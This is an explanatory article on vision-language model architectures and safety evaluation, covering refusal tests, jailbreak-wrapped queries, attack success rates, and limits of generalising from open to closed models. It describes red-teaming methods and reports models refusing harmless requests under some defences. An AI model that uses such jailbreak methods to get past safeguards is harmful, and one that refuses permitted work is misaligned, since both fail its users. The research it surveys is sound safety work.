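# Open vision-language models in AI safety research, and how far their results generalise

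## How vision-language models are built and tested for safety

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts. Developers have usually started with a finished text-only language model and added a component that converts images into a form it can process. Safety researchers want to know whether the combined model still declines dangerous requests, and whether a picture can change its answer.

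Much of the evidence in safety research on vision-language models comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, so anyone with the hardware can download and run the model. Many widely used assistants are closed systems that outsiders can reach only through the maker's interface. Researchers therefore often treat experiments on a few open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and the Qwen-VL series, as evidence about vision-language models in general. Whether the results generalise depends partly on how the models are built, since two models that both accept images may share most of their parts or almost none.

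### One image and one question

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which consists of a vision encoder, a small connector and a language model. Later that year, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*.

LLaVA-1.5 processes images with CLIP, a vision encoder trained on images and their captions so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder takes an image at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. It converts each square into a vector of 1,024 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024).

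The language model cannot use those vectors directly. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of 5,120 numbers, so the connector converts each image vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120. The connector was a single matrix multiplication in the first LLaVA and became a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5.

The picture and the question now have the same format. If the question is seven tokens long, the language model receives a sequence of 583 vectors, 576 from the image and seven from the text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The language model in LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of examples.

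Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, write the whole path compactly. With *x* for the image and *u* for the user's text, V for the encoder, F for the connector and LM for the language model:

answer = LM([F(V(*x*)); embed(*u*)])

The square brackets mean that one sequence follows the other. Each training example contains an image, a prompt and a correct answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce −log p(answer | *x*, *u*). This quantity is about 0.69 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

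The image vectors go where word vectors would, but they do not match the vectors of any words. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in a far larger model of the same design, built on the 743-billion-parameter language model GLM-5.2. They compared the directions of the average image vector and the average text vector on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.02 at the input and reached 0.91 only by layer 77, near the end of the network. Text-only safety training would not have covered inputs like these, which is one reason to test a model again after it gains vision.

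### Other ways to join images and text

The fusion mechanism is how image information enters the language model. LLaVA uses one called projected tokens. It is simple, but each patch of the image takes up a position in the input sequence, so detailed images require a lot of compute.

A resampler reduces computation by converting any number of image vectors into a fixed number. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) gave their model a set of 64 trainable vectors called queries. The resampler scores each query against all the image vectors and returns one weighted average per query, in which the best matches count most. Alibaba's first Qwen-VL also has a resampler, which outputs 256 vectors (*Qwen-VL*, 2023). Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, has no resampler. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a small projecting network in its place, much like LLaVA's. A result for "Qwen-VL"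 may therefore concern either mechanism, depending on the version.

With cross-attention, developers insert new layers between the existing layers of the language model, and in each new layer the text vectors take in information from the image vectors. The image vectors never join the sequence of words. Flamingo combines cross-attention with its resampler. To avoid disrupting the language model, Alayrac and colleagues multiply the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is a trainable number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the combined model initially gives the same output as the original language model, and images affect its output only once training moves α away from zero.

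Meta used cross-attention for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a design with a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. In the 405-billion-parameter model, these layers add about 100 billion parameters. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision is built this way on top of Llama 3.1, according to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025).

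Meta's Chameleon is an early-fusion model, trained on text and images from the start instead of being built from a text model. Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) describe in *MoMa* how it turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each an entry in a codebook of 8,192. These entries are part of the same 65,536-token vocabulary as the text. A single network learned to predict the next token, whether text or image, over roughly 10 trillion tokens of mixed material. Safety researchers therefore can't use one of their main methods on Chameleon, the paired comparison, which tests a vision-language model against the text model it was built from.

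Papers define "early fusion" differently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies the term to LLaVA and Qwen-VL, because the image vectors join the text before the first layer of the language model. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call LLaVA late fusion and reserve "early" for models with one shared space, such as Chameleon. They put Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, in a middle category, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) counts it as early fusion. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use the term to describe when image data enters training, and their "early" models keep a separate, already trained encoder. Here, early fusion means that images and text share one token space from the start of training.

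Under any of these definitions, developers are adding images earlier in training. Liew and colleagues tested the effect of this timing on models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of data, including images from the start preserved performance on text, while adding them afterwards favoured performance on images, though that advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend towards earlier images continues, fewer new models will be built as LLaVA was, by adding images to a finished text model.

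### Which weights training changes

Vision-language adaptation, the training that turns a text model into a vision-language model, usually has two stages. In each stage, developers choose which weights to update and which to freeze (leave unchanged).

Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 pairs of images and captions to train only the connector, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, so that the connector learned to produce output the language model could use. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and lists of object positions. The examples were conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions, with no category for refusing harmful requests.

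LLaVA-1.5 is trained in the same two stages, with 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second. The first stage took about six hours on eight A100 graphics processors and the second took about twenty, so a university group could run the whole procedure. The first stage may be unnecessary, since Karamcheti and colleagues skipped it and got models that were at least as good.

The original paper states that LLaVA's second training stage updates the whole language model. Some later accounts get this wrong. An and colleagues list LLaVA among systems with frozen language models, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes most of LLaVA's language model as frozen. This matters because updating the language model can change how it responds to harmful requests, even when there is no image.

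Other developers make different choices about which parts to train. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) reports four training stages, the first updating only the connector and the later ones updating every part. Meta trained the encoder and cross-attention layers of its Llama 3 vision models on about 6 billion image-text pairs while keeping the language model frozen. It then swapped in the weights of the instruction-tuned language model, the version trained to follow requests, and froze those too. Lee and colleagues went furthest, freezing both the encoder and the language model, GLM-5.2, and training only the 50-million-parameter connector between them. Their system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about pictures, when given the images and 42.3% without them.

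| Model | Vision encoder | Connector or added layers | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 | frozen | trained in both stages | frozen, then trained |
| Qwen2.5-VL | trained | trained | trained |
| Qianfan-VL | frozen, then trained | trained throughout | frozen, then trained |
| Llama 3 vision models | trained | trained | frozen |
| GLM-5.2 with the connector of Lee and colleagues | frozen | trained | frozen |

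The last column is the most relevant to safety. Meta froze the language model to preserve its performance on text, so a model built this way should handle a request without an image just as the underlying text model would. The same can't be assumed of LLaVA-1.5. Lee and colleagues note that most current vision-language models are trained by updating the encoder and the language model together, which makes Llama 3's frozen language model an exception.

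### A basic safety test

The simplest safety test is a list of harmful requests. The tester sends each one to the model, with or without an image, and a person or a program labels the responses. A response is a refusal if the model declines the request.

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, ran a test of this kind on three vision-language models and the text models inside them. They took five questions from each of eight prohibited areas and asked each question plainly and inside each of four jailbreak prompts, which had previously got ChatGPT to answer questions it should decline. This gave 200 queries. The text models received each query once, and the vision-language models received it twice, once with a related picture and once with a blank white image. Each pair of models therefore produced 600 responses, and the researchers read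 and labelled all 1,800.

They labelled responses as refusing, harmful, neutral or "not applicable". A neutral response might answer a question about screening job candidates by race with advice on preventing discrimination. The "not applicable" label covered repetition and nonsense. On 100 responses that more than one person labelled, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Careful readers with the same instructions evidently still disagree about a fair number of responses.

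Reading thousands of responses takes a long time, so many researchers use a judge model, which labels the responses of other models but makes errors. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) used one judge model to label unsafe responses and another to label refusals, and they reported the two rates separately.

The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of test inputs that draw a response the tester counts as a failure. Researchers use the term even when the "attack" is only a plainly worded request. Suppose a tester sends a model 40 harmful requests and gets 22 refusals, 6 neutral responses, 10 harmful ones and 2 nonsensical ones. The attack success rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the refusal rate is 22 out of 40, or 55%. The two do not add up to 100% because the other eight responses are neither harmful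 nor refusals.

A second tester might count everything except a refusal as a failure and report 18 out of 40, or 45%, for the same responses. A third might exclude the nonsensical responses and report 10 out of 38, or 26%. Repeated attempts widen the gap. If the tester sends each of the 40 requests in four different wordings and gets 24 harmful responses out of 160, the rate per response is 15%. But if those 24 responses come from 24 different requests, the model has failed at least once on 60% of the requests. All of these figures are correct, but published attack success rates are comparable only where the counting rules match.

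Small tests are also imprecise. If a model fails on 10 of 40 requests, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. A low attack success rate is not enough to make a model good, since a model that refused every request would score zero.

### Weights, data, code and products

"Open" can refer to a model's weights, training data or training code, which a developer may publish or withhold separately. Published weights let outsiders run the model, examine its internal activity and train it further. Published training data shows what the model learned from, including whether the data contained examples of refusal. If the developer also publishes the training code, another group can repeat the training and change one thing at a time.

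Liu and colleagues released all three for LLaVA, and LLaVA-1.5 uses only public data. Karamcheti and colleagues could therefore rebuild LLaVA-1.5 with their own code, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and reproduce its published performance. They also released their code and models. Nobody outside Alibaba could rebuild the first Qwen-VL this way. Its weights are public, but its training data, some 1.4 billion image-text pairs in the first stage, includes in-house material. Chameleon's weights are also available, but Rando and colleagues describe its pre-training data as proprietary. Meta explains in detail how it filtered the images for Llama 3, but some of the tools it names are internal or proprietary, so an outsider who followed the description could still end up with a different dataset.

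A model is also different from a product built around it. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that does not change, so researchers who keep the file can repeat a test years later on the same model, with the same instructions and settings. A closed system may add hidden instructions, a filter that screens images before they reach the model, and another that blocks certain answers, and its maker can change any of these without notice. When a closed system declines a request, outsiders often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The same uncertainty can arise when a company offers an open-weight model as a service with its own filters.

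### From one model to others

Two open models with a common ancestor can respond differently to the same kind of test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, which both descend from Meta's Llama models. It measured how much accuracy each model lost on questions about images that had been deliberately altered. Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy but lost less of it, especially when the alterations were large. The study did not measure refusals. It also cannot show why the results differed, because the models have different encoders, fusion mechanisms, language models and training data.

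When a study finds a weakness in one open model, the finding strictly covers only the checkpoint tested, with the study's prompts and way of counting results. To extend it to other models, researchers need some idea of where the weakness comes from. If it lies in the CLIP encoder, other models that use the same frozen encoder probably have it too. If it comes from the second training stage, which changed LLaVA's language model, Llama 3.2 Vision may well not have it. Extending the finding to closed systems is harder because their makers may not have disclosed the encoder, fusion mechanism or training, and the systems may use filters that no open checkpoint has.

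## Which models researchers use, from counts of published papers

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Most of these findings rest on one model and one dataset, though a few from the 2025 papers draw on as many as 19 models or 11 datasets. The catalogue is not limited to safety research, and language and vision-language models dominate it.

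Here, a finding is a claim about a specific model that existed before the paper, so results on models that researchers trained for their own paper do not count. The catalogue's developers scored the accepted papers by keywords in their abstracts and reviews and kept 972, roughly the top 15%. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, extracted the findings with supporting quotations, and found none in about 45% of these papers. A second language model, Claude Opus 5, confirmed every finding, though it disagreed about the key metric in around a fifth of the records.

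The keyword score may exaggerate the concentration, because it gives papers points for naming well-known models such as CLIP and Llama 3. Counting findings rather than papers also matters, because a paper that tests four models and reports something different about each would enter the catalogue as four one-model findings. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in their research, and 60% of them used more than one model family.

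*Modelpedia* also sorts findings by type of evidence. Observational evidence describes a pattern without measuring it against a reference. Correlational evidence compares measurements across models, layers or conditions without altering anything inside the model. Interventional evidence comes from changing something inside the model and recording the effect. Most findings are correlational. Closed models have almost no interventional findings because outsiders can't edit their internals, so what outside researchers know about causes inside models comes almost entirely from open ones. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many inferences need information available only for open-weight models.

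### How often abstracts name LLaVA

Lin (2025), in *Vision Language Models*, used a word-matching program to search the titles and abstracts of 26,104 papers from three large conferences, CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS, from 2023 to 2025. Among abstracts about vision-language work, the share naming LLaVA rose from 0.1% in 2023 to 1.2% in 2024 and 2.7% in 2025, the fastest growth of any model in the count. The 2025 share is about 70 papers and excludes NeurIPS, for which the data end in 2024.

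Counting the abstracts that name LLaVA is a poor measure of how many researchers use it, because many abstracts name no model. *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests a defence on several LLaVA models but mentions none of them in its abstract. Some of Lin's other figures also look wrong. The most frequently named model is ALIGN, an image-text model from 2021, at 5.1% in 2025, but the program converts all text to lower case, so it may be counting the verb "align". CLIP, the encoder inside LLaVA, gets only 0.2%, which is hard to believe. LLaVA's name is not an ordinary word, so the rise in its percentage is probably real, though the percentage itself is not a reliable measure of use.

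Full-text counts show that the most-used language models change quickly. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin found that 22.0% used Qwen in the first half of 2026, while Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked the scientific use of 62 language models and found that use of those released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. On that schedule, use of LLaVA-1.5 would have peaked in the first half of 2025.

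### Models in nine safety papers from 2026

The nine recent safety papers in the table below show which models have replaced LLaVA-1.5 and where it is still used. They are examples rather than a representative sample, so the share using each model is not a reliable estimate for the field.

Four of the papers compare many models or test a new kind of task. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) covers agents that operate websites, desktops and phones, and *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) covers risks in daily life. *EviSafe* (2026) asks models to report the evidence in an image as well as respond to the user. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether models refuse to locate objects in a picture when the purpose is harmful.

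The other five papers study a few models more closely. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) analyses the models' internal activity. The other four try to make models safer: *Risk Awareness Injection*, *SPARK* (2026), *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) and *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The last concerns models whose users can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off.

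| Paper | Open-weight models | Closed systems |
|---|---|---|
| *One Model, Two Modes* | Qwen3.5 (4B, 9B), Gemma 4 E4B | none |
| *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* | Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-8B, VisionReasoner-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| *MMA-SafetyBench* | Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B, Llama 3.2 Vision, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro, SEED-1.8 |
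| *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* | Qwen3-VL-4B; LLaVA as a second check | none |
| *SPARK* | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Chameleon-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL2-4B | none |
| *EviSafe* | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL (three sizes), InternVL3 (two sizes), LLaVA-OneVision, Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision |
| *When Safety Overrides Vision* | Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6, Phi-3-Vision | none |
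| *Risk Awareness Injection* | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6, DeepSeek-VL; LLaVA-1.5 and older Qwen models in an appendix | none |
| *When Helpers Become Hazards* | 15 models, including Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6, InternVL2.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

All nine papers include a Qwen model, and six include a LLaVA model. Only *Risk Awareness Injection* clearly uses LLaVA-1.5, in its appendix. The name "LLaVA" no longer refers to a single design. LLaVA-1.6 uses either Vicuna or Mistral as its language model, and the LLaVA-OneVision model in *EviSafe* uses Qwen2.

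New research questions can also make older models unsuitable. *One Model, Two Modes* uses Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and could not have used LLaVA-1.5 because it has no reasoning mode to switch on. LLaVA-1.5 remains more suitable for research on safety training. SafeLLaVA, for example, is LLaVA-1.5 with further safety training, and its developers trained Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL in the same way.

### Why researchers reuse the same models

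Many methods need access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, or to gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the output. The defence in *Risk Awareness Injection* finds the image vectors most similar to words for dangerous things and shifts them further towards those words before the language model processes them. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* measures refusals in two closed and three open models, but uses only two open ones, Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B, for further training.

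Hardware narrows the choice to small models. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) extracted the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of the mentions of open-weight models of known size. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on one graphics processor. The largest Qwen3-VL in *EviSafe* has 235 billion parameters, so its weights alone would need six 80-gigabyte processors. The seven models that *EviSafe* ran locally have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Much of the evidence from open models is therefore about small models, whatever their family.

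Some experiments need a model's published training recipe and data as well as its weights. SafeLLaVA's developers followed the recipes for LLaVA-1.5 and for VLGuard, an earlier safety-training dataset, changing only the learning rates. They combined 10,215 safety examples with varying numbers of ordinary instructions from LLaVA-1.5's training data. With no ordinary instructions, the average attack success rate was 10.4% and the model refused 1.0% of harmless requests. With 15,000, the rates were 19.2% and 0.1%. They chose 10,000 as a compromise. If LLaVA-1.5's training data had not been published, they would have had to find a substitute for the ordinary instructions.

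Old models also make it easier to compare a new defence with earlier ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested their defence against four existing ones, and their appendix extends the comparisons to LLaVA-1.5. Researchers who move to newer models have to rerun the old methods, as Wang, Yang and colleagues did for seven methods on three models. Four of those methods involve training, so the comparison required twelve trained models in addition to their own. A group with less computing power might reasonably stay with LLaVA.

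Researchers pay for each request to a closed model, and reasoning models are especially expensive because they generate a lot of text before they answer. The evaluation for HoliSafe-Bench, a safety benchmark with about 4,000 images, left out reasoning models such as Gemini-Pro because of this cost, although it did use paid closed models, including GPT-4o, as judges. In *One Model, Two Modes*, all three open models failed more often with reasoning switched on, by 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points on the harder set of harmful requests. A benchmark that leaves out reasoning models may therefore miss some of the less safe behaviour.

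### When several models are not independent evidence

When many groups study the same model, they can check each other's results and build on them. A study that tests many models can look broader than it is, because models often share parts.

The 18 models in *When Helpers Become Hazards* include two groups of closely related models. Two reasoning models, R1-Onevision and Mixed-R1, started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also on the list. A third reasoning model, MM-Eureka, started as InternVL2.5-8B, which is listed along with another version that had extra training. Counting each group once leaves 14 models. The models in *EviSafe* overlap in a similar way, since at least five of the eleven, including the one called LLaVA, contain a Qwen language model.

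Models with a shared weakness may fail together, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost. Suppose *n* models have equally variable results, with an average correlation of ρ between them. For estimating the average result across models, they are worth about as much as this many unrelated models:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the results from 18 models have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they are worth about as much as results from four independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two. These correlations are illustrative, and the true value will depend on what the study measures. Models with shared ancestry may also behave differently. R1-Onevision and Mixed-R1 both went through extensive further training, which could have changed how they refuse.

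One of the earlier defences that *One Model, Two Modes* tests is AdaShield, which changes the prompt. Its effect seems to depend heavily on the model family. With AdaShield, the share of harmless requests answered in both modes fell by 65.7 percentage points on the smaller Qwen3.5 model and 51.7 on the larger one, but by only 16.0 on Gemma 4. Testing only the two Qwen models would have given consistent results but a badly misleading idea of what AdaShield does to other models. Three models from two families are too few to show that family is the cause, but the second Qwen model clearly added less information than Gemma did.

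Research on closed models is also concentrated on one company's products. Dong and colleagues found that 95% of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic used one from OpenAI. They argue that researchers can then mistake features of that company's products, including its safety filters, for general properties of language models, and that errors become correlated across the literature.

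Shared models can also enter a study through its data and its judges. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V to write requests and responses for *SafeAtlas-VL*, a safety dataset of 1.5 million examples. Three judges, including a Qwen safety model, labelled them. The team had a different model check each item and used disagreements between the judges to mark uncertain cases. Even so, a researcher who evaluates a Qwen model on this dataset may be using questions and labels that came partly from other Qwen models.

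## What can be concluded and reproduced with open weights and with closed systems

Testing more closed systems may not make up for the literature's reliance on a few open models. Michaelov and colleagues argue that such tests support far fewer conclusions than researchers tend to draw from them, because closed systems raise three problems: versioning, credit assignment and information restriction. Their paper is about text models, but the argument also applies to models that read images.

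### Versioning

A test result is a guide to later behaviour only if the system stays the same. Companies update closed systems, sometimes without announcing it, and one product name can cover several versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version answered 21% of them directly and the June version 5%. When the same questions were placed inside a well-known jailbreak prompt, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5's rate on the plain questions rose slightly, from 2% to 8%. Readers of an image-safety test that reported only "GPT-4" could not tell which of these two quite different versions it described.

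Outside researchers can no longer repeat that comparison. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down the March version in March 2026 and scheduled the June version's shutdown for October 2026. OpenAI also retires models that read images. In June 2024 it announced the withdrawal of gpt-4-vision-preview, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and it shut the model down that December.

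Several closed systems tested in the 2026 safety papers have been retired or soon will be. *When Helpers Become Hazards* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in February 2026. *MMA-SafetyBench* tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, retired on November 30, and GPT-5, which OpenAI will shut down on December 11. Anyone who has the model files will still be able to run the open models in the same papers. Retirement also affects closed models used as judges. The HoliSafe-Bench evaluation used GPT-4o as a judge, and OpenAI will withdraw the last two dated versions of GPT-4o in January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six.

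Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring old models back, but until it does, the promise doesn't help someone who wants to rerun a test on them. Michaelov and colleagues think providers could reduce the versioning problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances that nothing else had changed. They knew of no provider that did so.

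### Credit assignment

When a closed system declines a question about a photograph, the refusal may come from the model, a filter or a system prompt (instructions the provider places before the user's message), and the tester usually can't tell which. The tester can correctly record that the product refused, but can't attribute the refusal to the model's safety training.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) asked 34 models to write code with which a language model could replicate itself. The only refusal came from Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers could identify the provider's content filter as what had blocked the request. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4 by June 2023, but they could not tell from the replies alone whether the company had changed the weights or the system around them.

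The problem is worse for research on the effect of adding images. If a closed system refuses more often when a request includes a picture, the vision-language model may be more cautious about pictures, or the product may have an image filter. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way to tell from outside which explanation is right. With an open-weight model, researchers can test the model alone, then add a known filter and measure the difference it makes.

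### Information restriction

Closed systems usually return only text, which doesn't show how close the model came to a different answer. For example, two models that always choose the most probable next token might refuse a request about an image in identical words, even though one gave the first token of its refusal a probability of 0.98 and the other gave it 0.52. The second model came much closer to saying something else. With open weights, a researcher can read each probability from a single run of the model.

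With a closed system, the researcher has to estimate the probability of a response by sending the same request many times and counting how often the response appears. This can easily miss rare failures. A response with a 1% chance of appearing will be absent from 100 attempts about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Asking the model how likely it was to refuse doesn't solve this, because its answer need not match its actual probabilities. Some providers return probabilities for the tokens the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that gives the probability of a token the researcher chooses.

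Researchers are also losing control over settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and testers often set it low so that repeated runs give consistent results. Anthropic's October 21, 2026 version of the Claude API rejects any request that sets temperature.

### What each kind of access supports

Michaelov and colleagues match these problems to research goals. The table follows their classification, with examples from image safety added.

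| Goal | Example | Closed system | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Showing that a system gave dangerous instructions about an image at least once | sufficient | sufficient |
| Generating solutions that people can check | Drafting test questions for human review | sufficient | sufficient |
| Evaluation | Measuring an attack success rate | only if versioning is solved | sufficient |
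| Comparison | Finding which of two models refuses more | only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | sufficient |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Asking whether images make a model refuse less | only if all three problems are solved | sufficient |
| Explaining behaviour from internal activity | Finding the layers involved in refusal | not sufficient | sometimes, since it may also need training data or code |

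Two entries need qualifying. Stable versions are enough to evaluate a closed system only if the researcher is measuring the whole product. Measuring the model inside it also requires solving credit assignment. The rating of "sufficient" for explaining an open model's behaviour from its outputs is generous. The checklist at the end of the same paper includes having enough information about design and training to rule out other explanations, and many open-weight models are released without it. LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision both have public weights, but they differ in so many ways that a gap between their scores has no clear cause.

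An existence proof is worth more in safety research than in most fields, because a single dangerous reply from a product with millions of users is already a problem. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and also that closed systems are the right thing to study to learn how people are affected now. Filters in these systems can confound experiments on the model, but they also help protect users.

### Four kinds of validity

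Open weights let a second group run the same model and check a result. They don't make the result true of any other model. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, provide a way to keep these matters apart. They treat research on large models as an attempt to measure what a change in training does. Write ψ for the training recipe, *a* for the change, ∅ for no change and *y* for the outcome. The effect of the change is then

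τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

where E is an average over random variation. If adding safety examples to LLaVA-1.5's training lowered its attack success rate from 60% to 20%, to take invented numbers, τ would be −40 percentage points. The ψ in the formula is important, because it ties the effect to one recipe.

The invented result could be wrong or misleading in four ways:

- Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable. Forty test requests and one training run might give −40 points by luck.
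- Internal validity concerns whether the change caused the difference. If the researchers also altered the learning rate, they can't tell which change mattered.
- External validity concerns whether the effect holds for the recipe of interest. The same examples might do much less for Qwen3-VL.
- Construct validity concerns whether the experiment measures what the question is about. If a judge model labels nonsense as safe, the attack success rate could fall because training had damaged the model.

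Open weights mainly help with internal validity, because researchers can change one part of a model and hold the rest fixed, but they still have to run that controlled comparison. König and colleagues describe comparing models that different developers have already released as an observational approach. Other differences between the models can distort such comparisons, and release date is a typical example. Newer models have newer architectures, but developers have also tuned their training data more closely to benchmark tasks, so a better score could come from either. Pooling many model families gives a larger sample but averages over effects that may differ between families.

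External validity is the main weakness of experiments on small stand-ins for large models. König and colleagues use "proxy model" for a model trained on a scaled-down version of the target's recipe, and even these have a mixed record. One team accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but such predictions often fail when the recipe changes. Relationships fitted on one mixture of training data may not hold for another, and conclusions about which data are best can reverse when other training settings change. Some abilities appear only above a certain size, so smaller models can't be used to study them.

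LLaVA-1.5 doesn't meet this definition of a proxy for a closed frontier system, since nobody built it as a smaller copy of one. Inferring the behaviour of such a system from LLaVA-1.5 is therefore harder than in the cases that König and colleagues review. They also point out that experiments on proxies alone can't establish whether the proxies predict how the target behaves. Researchers who want to make claims about closed systems need to test those systems, despite the three problems.

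### The disputed prime-number result

Even a careful test of a changing system can be hard to interpret. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, so GPT-4 seemed to have lost a mathematical skill.

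Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers instead of primes. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes without checking whether any number is prime. They interpreted both versions as guessing, and concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability.

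Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version called almost all the numbers composite. The June figures fit the critics' account well, but the March figure fits it less well, because a model that called every number prime would score only 50%.

The choice of composites may explain much of the disagreement. The revised test sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, so a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. The March version may have recognised the easy composites without being able to test the hard ones. The critics' main point still holds, since neither test shows that GPT-4 lost a skill it once had.

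Image-safety tests can go wrong in the same way. If every item is harmful, a model that recognises danger and a model that refuses everything get the same perfect score, so the test would not detect an update from one to the other. Scoring rules can also create apparent changes. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between two versions, largely because the later one, from June, put formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% between the same versions.

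Both sides could work out what had happened because the original team had published its prompts and the models' responses, and because OpenAI still offered both versions in 2023. Only the published files can still be used for this.

### Attempts to repeat published work

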